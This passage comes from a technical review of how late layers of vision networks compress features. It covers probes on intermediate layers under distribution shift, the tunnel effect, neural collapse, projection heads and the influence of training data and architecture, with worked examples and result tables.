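They consider a probe with weights **w** that minimises its average loss plus a penalty τ‖**w**‖², where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose we describe the features by uncorrelated directions, and direction *k* has variance λ<sub>k</sub>. Let *v*<sub>k</sub> be the change in the classifier's score when the features move by one standard deviation along that direction. The penalty then becomes

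τ Σ<sub>k</sub> *v*<sub>k</sub>² / λ<sub>k</sub>

A direction with a variance of 100 can therefore affect the score as much as one with a variance of 1, with a hundredth of the penalty. If the features of bird photographs vary a lot with the background and only a little with the bird, the probe will rely more on the background. Balancing the training data removes the link between background and label, but in a small sample some of that link can reappear by chance.

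Whitening rescales all directions to the same variance, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues whitened the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 before DFR. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but did not change it significantly on CelebA. The effect was larger for probes trained on unbalanced data, reaching 13.5 points on Waterbirds.

Uselis and Oh trained their probes on unwhitened features. The formula doesn't apply exactly to their L1 penalty, but feature scale matters there too. Part of the last layer's deficit with very few images could therefore come from how the probes were fitted, and comparing whitened features at every layer would show how much.

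### How much a new classifier can repair

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still holds that ordinary training produces sufficient features for all groups and calls last-layer retraining the state of the art. Two other recent studies allow a more exact answer.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the group balance of the data used to train the network and of the data used to refit its last layer. Refitting clearly helped only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data. The result was then close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds. This favours the last layer, since retraining the layers below it added little. It also means that much of the improvement in the few-shot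 experiments comes from the balanced data, whichever layer is probed. Hill and colleagues did not test earlier layers, so one of them could still be better.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage caused by a spurious cue. They divided networks into six blocks, the last being the classifier. They trained one network on images with the cue. Alongside it, they trained a second network that shared the first one's early blocks but whose later blocks learned from clean images, in which the cue does not predict the class. If the second network still made more errors than a network trained entirely on clean images, the extra errors must come from the shared blocks.

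On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained with the cue misclassified 18.2% of clean test images, compared with 2.1% for one trained on clean images, so the cue added 16.1 percentage points of error. Training only the final classifier on clean images removed about 10.8 of those points (67%). Training the fourth stage as well removed another 4.6 points (29%), and all the earlier blocks together accounted for less than one point.

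The pattern was similar for four architectures on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 with digits added as watermarks. The final classifier accounted for 67% to 88% of the lost accuracy, and the block before it for most of the rest. Retraining only the last layer can therefore recover most of the loss, but a classifier trained on features from before the last block can recover nearly all of it.

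A small vision transformer behaved like the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with 69% of the damage in the classifier and 23% in the last quarter of its blocks. Late transformer blocks can evidently lose useful information too, even though Uselis and Oh gained little from avoiding them. One important difference between the experiments is that Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained whole blocks, which can learn non-linear functions, whereas Uselis and Oh mostly fitted linear probes.

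### The same corruptions on two datasets

If the best layer depended only on the kind of shift, a user could find it on one dataset and use it on another. Uselis and Oh tested this with CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, which contain the same corruptions. For each corruption in each dataset, they trained separate probes on layers 3 to 8 of a ResNet-18 and compared the accuracies.

Layer 7 beat layer 8 for every corruption on both datasets. The best layer for a given corruption often differed between the datasets. On average, the best layer was layer 6 on CIFAR-10C and layer 7 on CIFAR-100C.

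The number of classes may explain the difference, because telling 100 classes apart may require more processing than telling 10 apart. But each dataset also has its own network, and with 5,000 training images per corruption, a probe is trained on about 500 images per class on CIFAR-10C and only 50 on CIFAR-100C. A probe on layer 6 has 4,096 weights per class, twice as many as one on layer 7, so the shortage of images may reduce its accuracy more. Uselis and Oh ran the 512-feature control only on CIFAR-10C, and repeating it on CIFAR-100C would help to separate these causes. A user who chose layer 6 based on the CIFAR-10C results and then used it on CIFAR-100C would average 42.7% with a linear probe, 1.3 points less than with the last layer.

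## How late layers compress images towards their training labels

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a probe on layer 6 of a ResNet-18 beat one on layer 8 by about five percentage points, even when both had 512 features and thousands of labelled training images. The fourth stage and the averaging after it must therefore weaken or remove something that helps to classify those images. The usual explanation is that late layers compress images, moving those with the same training label closer together and losing much of the other information that distinguished them. Part of this explanation has been proved, part is supported by measurements, and its application to some kinds of shift is still a conjecture.

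### Information about the label cannot grow with depth

The data-processing inequality that Alain and Bengio applied to networks implies that information about the label *Y* cannot increase from one layer's features to the next:

*I*(*Y*; **r**<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *I*(*Y*; **r**<sub>2</sub>) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*Y*; **r**<sub>L−1</sub>)

This is true of any network and any distribution of images and labels, including shifted ones. With unlimited data and no restriction on its form, a classifier on layer 5 could compute layers 6 to 8 itself and then apply the best layer 8 classifier. The best classifier on layer 5 is therefore at least as accurate as the best one on layer 8.

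A linear probe's accuracy can rise with depth while the information about the label falls, because the probe can't do the later layers' computation itself. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) treats a probe's performance as an estimate of the mutual information and shows that this estimate can increase from one layer to the next even as the true value decreases. The data processing inequality alone doesn't prove that late layers lose anything needed under a shift, because it also holds when every layer keeps all the information.

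### A worked example with shape and colour

Suppose that every image has a shape *s* and a colour *c*, each either +1 or −1. In training, colour predicts the label well. After the shift, shape and colour are independent, both values of each are equally common, and the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time. A middle layer holds the pair (*s*, *c*), while the last layer holds a single number,

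*z* = *c* + 0.1*s* + *ε*

where *ε* is Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A trained network doesn't add random noise, so *ε* stands for other details of the image that end up in the same feature.

If we refit a linear probe on each layer, using as many shifted images as it needs, the middle-layer probe can put all its weight on *s* and reach 75%, the highest accuracy possible. The last-layer probe can only compare *z* with a threshold. A good threshold is 1, halfway between the averages of *z* for the two shapes when the colour is +1. The probe then predicts *s* = +1 whenever *z* is above 1.

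| Colour | Shape | Average of *z* | Chance that *z* > 1 | Chance of getting the shape right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

For instance, an average of 1.1 is 0.2 standard deviations above the threshold, and a Gaussian variable exceeds such a threshold 57.9% of the time. The four cases are equally common, so the probe gets the shape right 54.0% of the time. Its accuracy on the label is

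0.75 × 0.540 + 0.25 × 0.460 = 0.520

or 52.0%. A threshold of −1 does equally well by symmetry, and a threshold of 0 gives only 50.6%. Yet *z* remains a good feature for the training task, since its sign matches the colour 97.5% of the time.

A non-linear classifier helps little. The best one predicts *s* = +1 when *z* is above 1 or between −1 and 0, and reaches 53.4% accuracy. Most of the information about shape is gone by the last layer, which holds less than 0.01 bits about the label, compared with 0.19 bits in the middle layer.

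Without the noise, *z* would take four values, one for each combination of shape and colour. A linear probe would reach 62.5% and a non-linear one 75%, because the shape would still be fully recoverable. Low accuracy from a linear probe can therefore mean either that the information is gone or that it is present but hard to extract linearly. In Uselis and Oh's ResNet-18, non-linear probes on the last layer were less than a percentage point more accurate than linear ones, which looks more like the noisy case.

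### Why training does not preserve the rest

The cross-entropy loss depends on the last-layer features only through the class scores. If **h** is the feature vector, **W** the final classifier's weights, **p** the predicted probabilities and **y** a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the loss with respect to **h** is

**W**<sup>T</sup>(**p** − **y**)

The entries of **p** − **y** add up to zero, so with *K* classes this gradient can point in at most *K* − 1 independent directions. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, that is at most 9 of the 512 directions. Changing the features in the other 503 doesn't change the loss. The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes confident and correct, whichever features it uses. If colour already gives the right answer for most images, keeping shape as well reduces the loss only slightly. Weight decay, a common penalty on large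 weights, tends to shrink the weights that carry features that do little to reduce the loss.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that images that look different can have identical class scores. They built an invertible ImageNet network, whose input could be reconstructed exactly from its output. The network used only 1,000 of its output numbers as class scores. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining output numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the first image's class scores. Gradient descent found such images for an ordinary ResNet-152 too, though their scores matched only approximately.

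These experiments concern the class scores, but the last-layer features can contain information that the scores don't use. The final layer of the invertible network kept all the information in the image, and the network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. A network can therefore classify about as well as a ResNet-18 without losing any information. An ordinary network loses some because different inputs can produce the same features. For example, ReLU sets all negative values to zero, and subsampling drops some positions.

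A network with skip connections can still lose features this way, because each residual block passes on only the sum *F*(*x*) + *x*. If *x* contains the shape *s* and the block has learned to add −0.9*s*, only 0.1*s* remains, and other values added in the same direction can hide even that. A standard ResNet can also lose information through the ReLU after each addition, and through skip connections that sample only some of the positions where the grid halves between stages. A vision transformer has no ReLU on its residual stream, but its blocks can cancel or hide a feature in the same way.

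### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a whole run of late layers mainly compresses representations. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers; VGG-19, a convolutional network without skip connections; and ResNet-34. Linear probes fitted to the layers reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 4 of a 13-layer MLP, layer 7 of VGG-19 and layer 20 of ResNet-34. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

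Compression was measured by numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's features vary noticeably. It is the number of singular values of the features' covariance matrix that are larger than a thousandth of the largest. If the singular values are 50, 20, 3, 0.08 and 0.01, the cut-off is 0.05 and the numerical rank is 4. In the tunnels of the MLP and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. The ResNet-34 had a higher rank, with a sharp peak at layer 29, the end of its third stage.

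Masarczyk and colleagues next trained probes on labelled images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy and rank both fell across the tunnel, and the last layer before it usually gave the highest accuracy. In the ResNet-34, accuracy on other datasets also peaked at layer 29. This match suggests the lost directions mattered, but a low numerical rank doesn't prove information is missing. Because singular values of a covariance matrix measure variance, the cut-off excludes any direction whose standard deviation is below about 3% of the largest. A probe could still use such a direction if its weights were large enough.

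In a more direct demonstration of the loss, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which lowered its accuracy on the first five from 92% to 51%. They tried to recover that accuracy by fitting a new probe to labelled images of the first five classes. The probe reached 56.1% on the features after the tunnel and 74.4% on the features just before it. Swapping the tunnels from before and after the second round of training changed accuracy by only about a point, so the compression was not specific to either set of classes.

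Skip connections reduced the drop in accuracy on new classes but did not prevent it. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed them from ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, accuracy on the training task levelled off about two layers earlier, and accuracy on the new classes fell more steeply. The peak at layer 29 also disappeared, which suggests that the skip connections caused it.

Most of these tests used new classes. The exception was STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its images from a different source. Accuracy fell least on STL-10. A layer that keeps mainly what separates the training classes should still work fairly well when the classes stay the same, so results on new classes probably overstate how much the tunnel matters for shifts within one task. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) later found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained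 Models?* that the tunnel is not universal.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of this compression. Late in training, the last-layer features of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages become equally far apart. If *K* classes collapse completely, their averages span only *K* − 1 directions, so one would expect a numerical rank of about ten on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

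Researchers measure the shrinking with a quantity called NC1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, define it as

NC1 = (1/*K*) trace(Σ<sub>W</sub> Σ<sub>B</sub><sup>†</sup>)

Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance of the features around their own class average, and Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. † marks the pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of an inverse when a matrix has none. A lower value means tighter or better separated classes.

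The pseudo-inverse is slow to compute for large layers, so Uselis and Oh used the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV). For classes *i* and *j*, it is

*V*<sub>ij</sub> = (Var<sub>i</sub> + Var<sub>j</sub>) / (2‖μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>‖²)

where μ is a class's average feature vector and Var the average squared distance from it. The score for a layer is the mean over all pairs of classes.

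In the last layer of the shape-and-colour example, using the two colours as classes gives class averages of +1 and −1, so the squared distance between them is 4. Each class has a variance of 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, so the CDNV is (0.26 + 0.26)/(2 × 4) = 0.065. Using the shapes as classes gives a very different result.

| Classes | CDNV at the middle layer | CDNV at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 0.25 | 0.065 |
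| Two shapes | 0.25 | 31.25 |

The last layer has collapsed by colour, which has mixed the two shapes almost completely. So whether a layer is "collapsed" depends on which labels we use to measure it. Collapse by the training labels can remove information that another task needs. If a layer has collapsed by the new task's labels, that is a sign that it suits the task.

This explains why Li and colleagues found that more collapse went with better results. They measured NC1 at different depths of a pretrained ResNet-34 and ViT-Base, using CIFAR-10 images and labels, and trained a probe at each depth. Layers with lower NC1 had higher CIFAR-10 accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear. It was weaker when they measured collapse on the pretraining data. Less collapsed features transferred better up to a point, but random features are also diverse and transfer badly.

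Uselis and Oh measured CDNV in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using corrupted versions of the same images. Layer 8 was the most collapsed in both networks, but in Li and colleagues' results the most collapsed layer depends on the new task. Uselis and Oh attribute the difference to having measured collapse on the classes their networks had learned, whereas Li and colleagues used general-purpose networks and a new dataset.

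Differences between the two measures may also contribute. NC1 ignores variation in directions where the class averages are equal, while CDNV counts it. In the example's middle layer, with the colours as classes, NC1 is 0 even though the CDNV is 0.25, because images of the same colour vary only in shape. A linear probe can also ignore such variation. Early layers contain a lot of it, so their CDNV can be high even when their classes are easy to separate. On CIFAR-10C, layer 8 has the lowest CDNV but is less accurate than layer 6.

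### Which features weaken with depth

NC1 and CDNV measure how much a layer has compressed its input but don't identify what information it has lost. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, investigated this using artificial images whose shape, texture and colour could be varied separately. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one of these features. They then fitted linear probes for all three features to the late layers of the trained networks and of untrained ones.

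Training made the target feature easier to read and the other two harder, although probes for those two still did better than chance. In the trained AlexNet, accuracy on the other two features was highest at the end of the convolutional layers and fell in each later layer. It also fell in the untrained AlexNet, so the decline comes partly from passing through more layers and only partly from training.

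Training can make a feature harder to read from a network even when the feature predicts the label. In one experiment, colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could read colour from AlexNet almost perfectly but was much less accurate for shape, and at two layers shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read after training. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read in the untrained network. The tendency to rely on easy features, even when harder ones predict the label as well or better, is called simplicity bias. It probably plays a part in Colored MNIST too, since colour is easier to extract than the shape of a digit.

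Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. They trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros containing two features. A linear layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which no linear function of the inputs can express. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label 80% of the time and the hard one agreed 90% of the time.

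Probes on the last hidden layer could recover the hard feature reliably only if the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. Single input digits were still readable with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to predicted nothing, so the network had kept some information about the digits without computing their XOR. A linear probe on an earlier layer would not help in this case, because the XOR is no easier to express in terms of the raw inputs. An intermediate layer classifier can help only with features that the network makes available at some depth and later weakens.

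### Why features before a projection head transfer better

Some training methods deliberately use an earlier layer. They add a small network called a projection head on top of the main one, train both together, then discard the head and use the features below it. This is standard in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, proved why this can help in simplified networks. Consider two linear layers with weight matrices **W**<sub>1</sub> and **W**<sub>2</sub>. If training starts from suitably balanced weights and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, then at every moment

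**W**<sub>1</sub>**W**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> = **W**<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>**W**<sub>2</sub>

Both layers then scale features by the same amounts, so the second layer squares any imbalance from the first. Suppose a network ends up giving colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0.1. After the first of two layers, shape has a weight of √0.1, or about 0.32. In a four-layer network, its weight would be about 0.56, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.1 after successive layers. The relationship between neighbouring layers holds for deep linear networks with any loss, including supervised losses.

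No information disappears in this case as long as every weight is above zero, and rescaling the features would undo the imbalance. The imbalance still matters because a penalised probe uses small-scale features less, as Holstege and colleagues showed for the last layer. Xue and colleagues proved that a probe placed before the head needs fewer training examples than one placed after it when the network has given the relevant feature too little weight, and more when that feature already has the most weight. This matches the usual pattern, in which late layers do best on the training task and earlier ones sometimes do better under shift.

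With non-linear layers, a feature can vanish altogether. Xue and colleagues analysed a two-layer network trained to predict a class, such as dog or cat, from inputs that also contained a subclass, such as the breed. They proved that the subclass's weight goes to zero after the second layer but stays above a fixed positive value after the first. Their activation function outputs zero for small inputs, so once the second layer's output for the subclass reaches zero, its gradient also becomes zero and the first layer stops changing.

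The proof depends on strong assumptions. The network processes each feature separately, its starting weights satisfy particular conditions, and the loss is squared error or a contrastive loss, not cross-entropy. The network is also trained without weight decay, which would eventually shrink the first layer's weight for the subclass to zero too, removing the earlier layer's advantage. Xue and colleagues argue that the weight decay people normally use is too small to do this in a realistic training time.

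Their experiments with real images agree with the theory. They trained a ResNet-18 with a projection head on CIFAR-100, using 20 broad categories as labels, and then trained probes to tell all 100 classes apart. The probes reached 33.7% accuracy on features from before the head and 29.7% on features from after it. On the 20 broad categories, the two accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. So the head removed detail within the categories with almost no effect on accuracy at the training task.

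Xue and colleagues also tested a shift with unchanged classes, using UrbanCars, a set of car images with spurious cues. Average accuracy across probes trained on 2 to 128 examples was 82.2% for an ordinary network and 86.1% for one trained with a head and probed below it. They then replaced the trainable head with a fixed one that only multiplied successive features by smaller and smaller numbers. That gave 87.0%, which suggests unequal weighting of features explains the gain on UrbanCars. But on CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised training, the fixed head produced only about a third of the trainable head's gain in accuracy on the 100 classes.

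*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reports that the more layers a head had, the less compressed the features below it were on the training data, and the better they transferred to CIFAR-10. The added layers apparently do some of the compression that would otherwise happen lower in the network.

### Testing whether compression causes the loss

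In the tunnel study, rank and accuracy fell together, but a third factor could have caused both. A better test is to change the amount of compression and see whether accuracy changes. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) changed the compression by making the class scores smaller at the start of training. This has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature *T*, a number that divides the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

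When the scores start small, all classes have nearly equal probabilities, and the network has to enlarge its scores to reduce the loss. Masarczyk and colleagues found that it does so by aligning the strongest directions of neighbouring layers. The gains along those directions multiply from layer to layer, while the other directions fall behind. If two equally strong directions grew by factors of 1.5 and 1.1 at each layer, the first would be about 22 times as large as the second after ten layers. Low-rank features also limit the rank of the gradients in the next layer, which makes it harder for training to restore the lost directions.

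The table compares ordinary training with training from small scores. It gives the rank of the class scores and the shortfall, which is how far the last layer's probe falls below the best layer's on data from another distribution, as a normalised percentage.

| Training data | Network | Rank, ordinary | Rank, small scores | Shortfall, ordinary | Shortfall, small scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
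| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | 59 | 19% | 50% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 42 | 6% | 52% |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The shortfall rose in every case, even where accuracy on the training task was comparable. This is much stronger evidence for a causal link than the matching curves in the tunnel study. In the CIFAR-10 row, the shortfall nearly doubled while the rank of the class scores stayed at 9, so rank is not the whole explanation. Smaller starting scores also affect training in other ways, so compression may not be the only thing that changed.

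The causal evidence is weaker for shifts within one task. The examples that Masarczyk and colleagues plot use networks trained to recognise animals and objects, with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the shifted data. The UrbanCars results are closer to a test of this, because the classes stay the same and the training method changes, but they involve spurious cues, not damaged images. For corrupted images, Uselis and Oh suggest a different explanation, that late features move further than earlier ones when the images change. Training networks at several temperatures and probing every layer on CIFAR-10C would help show whether compression also lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

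## How training data and architecture change the compression

The original tunnel experiments used networks trained on CIFAR, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. In 2024, Harun and colleagues tested whether late layers also lower accuracy on new datasets when the training images are larger and more varied. The effect ranged from severe to almost nothing, depending largely on the training data. These results are the main evidence against the claim that late layers always lower accuracy on new datasets.

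### Measuring the strength of a tunnel

The study covers 64 networks, including VGGs, ResNets and small vision transformers. Of these, 52 were trained on all or part of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. Harun and colleagues fitted 8,604 linear probes to the networks' layers. To test distribution shift, they used eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds and aircraft, and trained probes on labelled images from each. Nearly all the classes in these datasets were new to the networks.

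For each network and dataset, they calculated how much of the best layer's accuracy the last layer retains:

*r* = 100 × (last-layer accuracy / best-layer accuracy)

If the last layer reaches 60% and the best layer 80%, *r* is 75. They averaged *r* over the eight datasets and sorted the networks into four groups.

| Average *r* | Tunnel | Number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | Negligible | 4 |
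| 90 to 95 | Weak | 8 |
| 80 to 90 | Medium | 13 |
| Below 80 | Strong | 39 |

Late layers hurt performance in most of these networks. However, the proportions depend on the choice of networks, half of which were trained without any augmentation.

This measure also changes where a tunnel begins. The original study's 95% rule uses accuracy on the training task, whereas Harun and colleagues place the start at the layer with the highest accuracy on the new dataset. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32-pixel images, the tunnel starts at layer 14 under the 95% rule, but accuracy on new datasets is already falling from layer 9.

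### Classes, augmentation and image size

The number of training classes mattered most. Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 raised average *r* from 35.8 to 73.4. The two datasets have the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. A second experiment varied the numbers of classes and images separately, using an 11-layer VGG and 32-pixel images from ImageNet-100.

| Classes | Images per class | Average *r* |
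|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 200 | 68.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 500 | 78.0 |
| 100 | 700 | 77.2 |

The first three rows all use 10,000 images, so the rise from 29.6 to 79.6 comes from dividing the images among more classes. This fits the loss-based explanation of compression, because the loss depends on at most nine directions of the last-layer features when there are ten classes, but up to 99 when there are 100.

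Training on more images per class hardly changed *r* but produced better features. With augmentation, accuracy on the training task rose from 33.2% at 100 images per class to 61.6% at 700, and accuracy on the new datasets improved too. Because *r* only compares layers of the same network, it doesn't reflect improvements that all the layers share.

Extra training classes may help only if they resemble the new data. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer after a single training step. Training on two classes gives the features one main new direction, **β**, which is proportional to the difference between the two classes' average inputs. The features of a new class with average input **μ** cluster more tightly when |**β**<sup>T</sup>**μ**| is larger, and the sign of **β**<sup>T</sup>**μ** shows which training class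 the new class resembles. Training moves two new classes apart if their signs differ, but makes them harder to separate if their signs match.

Training a network to tell cats from trucks should help it separate foxes from vans, but may push foxes and wolves together. If **β**<sup>T</sup>**μ** is zero for an unseen class, training adds nothing useful for that class. In experiments on real images, Yoo and colleagues found that adding related training classes improved the clustering of unseen classes, but adding dissimilar ones did not. A model with one hidden layer can't show how compression builds up with depth, but its results suggest that the number of training classes is too crude a measure of diversity.

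Augmentation had the second-largest effect. Across 256 paired comparisons, training with random crops and horizontal flips raised average *r* from 64.3 to 78.4.

Larger images raised average *r* less, from 68.6 at 32 pixels to 69.8 at 64, 77.3 at 128 and 78.4 at 224. In vision transformers trained without augmentation, larger images lowered *r*. The smaller transformer's average fell from 95.3 at 32 pixels to 63.6 at 224. On the flowers dataset, its last-layer accuracy fell from 39.4% to 26.5%, while its best-layer accuracy, inferred from *r*, rose from about 41% to 65%. The high *r* at 32 pixels therefore reflected poor accuracy at every layer. With augmentation, the last layer of the 224-pixel transformer reached 60.9% on flowers, so the network no longer lost most of the accuracy gained in its earlier layers.

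### Depth and other architectural choices

Deeper networks had stronger tunnels, indicated by a lower average *r*. Average *r* was 89.2 for the 11-layer VGG and 69.4 for the 17-layer one. The difference was smaller for ResNets (70.5 for ResNet-18 and 62.8 for ResNet-34) and transformers (87.0 with 12 blocks and 83.7 with 18).

Early pooling also made a large difference. The standard VGG halves the image grid five times, which reduces a 32×32-pixel image to a single position. When Harun and colleagues removed the first two halvings, average *r* rose from 64.9 to 84.4. When they also used augmentation, the 11-layer version reached 99.0, so even a network trained on tiny images can avoid a tunnel.

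Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Networks with more parameters per training image had lower *r*, but the main test compared an 11-layer VGG with a ResNet-34, which also differ in depth and design. The finding that a larger first filter hurts has the same problem, because it also comes from comparing a VGG with a ResNet.

To separate such influences, Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts *r* from eight properties of a network and its training, then estimated each property's contribution. The choice between a vision transformer and a convolutional network mattered least. Average *r* does differ, at 81.7 for transformers, 75.4 for VGGs and 69.0 for ResNets, but in the model, other properties account for most of this difference. The model explains about 62% of the variation in *r*, so influences not captured by the eight properties may also matter.

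The size of the class scores at the start of training may be one influence on how much a network compresses its features. In their work on softmax temperature, Masarczyk and colleagues found that VGG-19 naturally starts with smaller scores than a ResNet. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its last layer fell 64% short of its best layer on shifted data, compared with 29% for ResNet-18. Reducing VGG-19's starting scores further left the shortfall at 64%. Layer width, starting weights and the placement of normalisation steps all affect these scores, so two convolutional networks can compress their features very differently.

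The late layers may also do more than compress. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment where a network learns one set of classes and then another, using a ResNet-18 and two halves of ImageNet-100. They then replaced the tunnel of the network saved after the first task with the tunnel saved after the second. Accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32-pixel images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224-pixel images. In the original study, the same swap changed accuracy by only about a point. The larger drops show that the original study's conclusion that the tunnel is not specific to any set of classes does not hold in general.

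### Networks trained on ImageNet-1K

Most people who reuse a vision network start from one trained on the full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K). Harun and colleagues tested eight of these networks. They reported a weak tunnel in the two ResNet-50s and none in the others, although average *r* values of 82.0 and 86.2 are "medium" by their own cut-offs.

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Dividing a last-layer accuracy by *r*/100 gives the accuracy of the best layer. Each of the last three columns of the table gives the last layer's accuracy followed by the best layer's, in per cent. SwAV, MAE, DINO, MUGS and FCMAE are pretraining methods that don't use labels.

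| Network and training | Average *r* | Flowers | Aircraft | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 82.0 | 60.0 / 91.4 | 17.2 / 46.2 | 47.0 / 51.1 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 86.2 | 50.9 / 72.8 | 18.4 / 31.7 | 35.9 / 43.2 |
| ViT-Base, supervised | 96.2 | 83.7 / 89.3 | 29.5 / 33.8 | 52.5 / 54.9 |
| ViT-Base, MAE | 97.9 | 77.8 / 80.9 | 27.3 / 27.3 | 43.4 / 44.0 |
| ViT-Base, DINO | 99.7 | 87.1 / 88.4 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
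| ViT-Base, MUGS | 99.5 | 92.3 / 92.4 | 53.3 / 55.5 | 64.5 / 64.5 |
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 95.9 | 53.0 / 59.4 | 30.2 / 33.6 | 66.0 / 67.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2, FCMAE | 95.4 | 54.9 / 61.5 | 26.6 / 31.4 | 67.5 / 67.9 |

A classifier on the last layer of the supervised ResNet-50 loses about 30 percentage points on both flowers and aircraft. The supervised ViT and the two ConvNeXts (convolutional networks that borrow some design choices from transformers) lose roughly 3 to 7 points on these datasets, even though they have no tunnel by the study's definition. Only the DINO and MUGS transformers lose almost nothing.

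Of the three datasets, ImageNet-R is the most relevant to shifts within one task because it keeps ImageNet's classes and changes the style. On ImageNet-R, the last layer loses 4 points in the supervised ResNet-50 and 7 in the SwAV ResNet-50, but at most 2.4 in the other networks. The gap between ResNets and transformers that Uselis and Oh found on corrupted CIFAR images therefore also appears with larger images and a different shift.

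Based on their results, Harun and colleagues proposed a revised tunnel hypothesis, in which a network still has an extractor of *K* layers followed by a tunnel, but *K* grows with the diversity of the training data. If the data are diverse enough, *K* equals the total number of layers and there is no tunnel.

The ImageNet networks fit this only in part. All eight learned from the same photographs, and the supervised ResNet-50 was trained with heavy augmentation much like that used for the supervised ViT and ConvNeXt. Yet its average *r* is about 14 points lower than theirs. Masarczyk and colleagues also strengthened the tunnel of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K by making its starting scores smaller, without changing the data. Diverse training data make a tunnel less likely but do not rule one out. How diverse the data must be also depends on the new task. In large pretrained transformers,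 Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer for a probe moves earlier as the new data become less like the pretraining data.

### Whether this contradicts the gains from earlier layers

An earlier layer can give a useful gain even when a network counts as having no tunnel. A fall from 80.0% at the best layer to 76.5% at the last gives an *r* of 95.6, which counts as no tunnel, and many of the gains reported for intermediate layers are no larger than that. Comparing Uselis and Oh's best intermediate layers with deep feature reweighting gives an *r* of 96.0 on MultiCelebA and 98.8 on CelebA, and their layer-by-layer results give 97.8 on CIFAR-100C. CIFAR-10C, at about 93, would count as a weak tunnel. Only Colored MNIST would count as a stronger one, because the intermediate layer's lead of 16.8 points means that *r* can be at most 83.2.

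Harun and colleagues may have missed further gains because of how they prepared the features for the probes. They averaged each convolutional layer's output down to a 2-by-2 grid and averaged all the patch vectors in the transformers. This removes more positional detail from early layers than from late ones. In the convolutional networks, the last-layer probe apparently also used a 2-by-2 grid, so the study would miss most of what a classifier gains by avoiding the network's final averaging step.

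Testing mainly on new classes probably overstates the loss for shifts within one task. Harun and colleagues left biased datasets, such as those with spurious cues, to future work. Their probes were also trained on labelled images from each new dataset, so *r* does not measure how a classifier trained only on unshifted images performs on shifted ones.

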